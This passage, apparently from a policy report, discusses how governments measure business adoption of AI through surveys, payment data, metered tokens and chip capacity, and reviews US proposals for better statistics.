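The figures for firms in the first two rows come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), and the figure for workers comes from Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The 78% figure comes from a survey of executives, and Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, attributes it to the weighting. The figure also depends on the definition of AI. Goldschlag notes that the executives were asked about technologies ranging from language models to robots and autonomous vehicles, and that only 54% of US firms used language models to generate text.

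Payment records are another way to measure AI's spread. More than half of the businesses in data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, paid for AI in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Goldschlag warns that Ramp's customers don't represent American businesses as a whole.

Like the British adoption surveys described earlier, these figures don't show how much anyone uses AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

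The Census Bureau's question about jobs has a similar weakness. When the bureau asked how AI had affected employment over the previous six months, 2.3% of businesses reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reads these answers as good news so far, but they don't show AI's net effect on the number of jobs, because a company that cut 5,000 jobs counts as much as one that hired a single person.

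Businesses have become better at predicting their adoption of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did, according to a BEA comparison that TechInformed describes. Asking businesses about their plans may therefore give governments a few months' notice of changes in AI use.

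### Asking about staff and spending

A British government survey, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), collects more detail. Researchers interviewed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April 2026. The survey covers the percentage of staff who use AI, how often businesses use it and what they spend on it, and it treats intensive adopters as a separate group.

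Getting this detail means relying on a smaller sample. If a quarter of the businesses used AI, fewer than 900 could answer the question about spending. That is enough for a national estimate, but probably too few for reliable figures on each industry.

The Census Bureau's larger Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which covers about 350,000 companies, could fill this gap. Goldschlag reports that the 2025 edition was due to ask businesses in many sectors about their AI expenses. According to Newsroom America, the bureau published the figures for 2024 in November 2026. If the next edition follows the same schedule, the first AI figures would appear in late 2027.

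The bureau also planned to remove software from the survey's questions about capital spending, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*. If it made both changes, it would gain data on AI that businesses record as an expense and lose data on AI that they record as an asset. A business that replaced a multi-year AI license with a monthly subscription would seem, in the data, to have started using AI.

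### Counting tokens

Brookings proposes a faster measure, a "Generative AI Intensity Index", based on an idea from the policy group SeedAI. AI providers would convert the tokens or queries they already meter into "normalized token equivalents", a common unit for text, images and other output. They would then report totals by industry and region. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, could set the measurement and reporting rules.

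The main difficulty is choosing the conversion rate. Suppose a retailer uses a small model to sort 900,000 emails, at 1,000 tokens each and $1 per million tokens, and a law firm uses a large model to review 2,000 contracts, at 50,000 tokens each and $10 per million. A person would need four seconds per email and 1.5 hours per contract.

| Basis | Retailer | Law firm | Retailer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
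| Tokens | 900 million | 100 million | 90% |
| Tokens weighted by price | $900 | $1,000 | 47% |
| Human working time | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 25% |

Weighting tokens by their base-year prices seems most practical, because statisticians combine other products the same way. But the resulting index would still rise whenever a new model used more tokens for the same task.

Providers would also struggle to report usage by industry. Goldschlag explains that industry codes apply to individual workplaces, while a provider's records may cover a whole company. A supermarket chain, for example, might use one account for its shops, warehouses and head office. Resale causes another error. If a law firm uses a drafting program whose maker buys tokens from an AI developer, the developer records the software company as the customer.

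Goldschlag suggests that AI companies share customer information with statistical agencies, which could match it to their records of businesses. Brookings wants providers to remove identifying details before sharing data, but the agencies could not match anonymous customers. Since US law already protects confidential business data held by the Census Bureau, giving the bureau customers' names seems better, though resellers would have to report too.

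The index would miss some AI use. A bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers has no outside provider to meter its use. If many banks switched to this, the index would fall while their use of AI rose. Foreign providers might also refuse to report, and a tax on tokens would give every provider a reason to report fewer. But providers could report the AI they use in their own research, which a survey of customers would not cover.

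### Counting chips

Estimates of installed computing power include chips on a firm's own premises and don't require providers to share metered usage data. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how many AI agents could run on all the AI chips sold to date. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

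By comparison, the share of US businesses using AI rose by only about a quarter between mid-November 2025 and late June 2026, from 17.3% to 21.7%. The two figures cover different periods and countries, but both could easily be right. Existing users may be doing much more with AI, and households and AI companies use it too. Some of the capacity may also be idle or used to train models.

Capacity is therefore an upper limit on use, and it is a poor guide to where the users are, since a data center in Virginia can serve a bank in Spain. It would be more informative alongside usage data from providers' meters. If capacity grew 4.6-fold and metered use only doubled, statisticians would know to look for idle chips, more training, models that need more computing per token, or unmetered AI use.

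### Proposals in Washington

Goldschlag's essay, written for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organization, makes 11 recommendations. They mostly build on surveys and records that already exist, and none would change how the national accounts classify AI:

- **New questions.** The Census Bureau would ask detailed questions about AI every year. The BLS would add AI to its household survey and to its monthly survey of hiring and layoffs.
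- **Better employment records.** The Census Bureau would add occupations to its quarterly employment data and link those data to its surveys of AI use, to more university records and to a national directory of new hires.
- **Data from AI companies.** The companies would share customer data with agencies and use a standard method to sort usage by task.
- **Research and start-ups.** The government would track new AI businesses and support studies that use confidential data on individual firms.

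The employment records seem the most valuable part. They cover millions of workers, so they could show whether firms that use AI hire fewer junior accountants than other firms in the same industry. The comparison would not prove that AI caused any difference, because firms that adopt AI may also differ in other ways.

Asking employers directly is simpler. A bipartisan group of senators urged agencies to collect data on how many hires, job postings and layoffs businesses attribute directly to AI. Goldschlag supports a similar question but expects the answers to become less reliable over time. A firm that reorganizes after adopting AI may not know whether AI or the reorganization led it to cut a job.

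The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls on the BLS, the BEA and the Census Bureau to study AI's effect on the labor market. The plan and two bills before Congress as of mid-2026 would bring this work together in an AI Workforce Research Hub. A hub could stop agencies from using incompatible definitions, but it would still depend on them for data.

### Choosing a measure

A government's choice of measure should depend on its question:

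| Question | Most useful measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI replacing workers? | Surveys of AI use linked to employment records | Firms that adopt AI may differ in other ways |
| Is AI reducing tax revenue? | Payroll and profit records by industry | They don't show whether AI is the cause |
| How much does the country depend on foreign AI? | Purchases by the supplier's home country | Suppliers may bill from a third country |
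| How fast are businesses deploying AI? | Providers' meters, checked against chip capacity | Meters miss AI on firms' own machines |

Spending on AI can be a very misleading guide to its effect on tax revenue. The insurer pays $600,000 a year for AI that replaced 250 employees, who had cost it $15 million a year. The lost payroll tax alone is more than $2 million, over three times what the insurer spends on AI.

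Installed capacity is an equally poor guide to dependence on foreign suppliers. A country could have many data centers but rely on a foreign company that owns them and can withdraw its models. Another might import all its chips but run open-weight models, which a foreign developer could not switch off. Governments therefore need to know who controls the models and servers, as well as how much businesses pay foreign suppliers.
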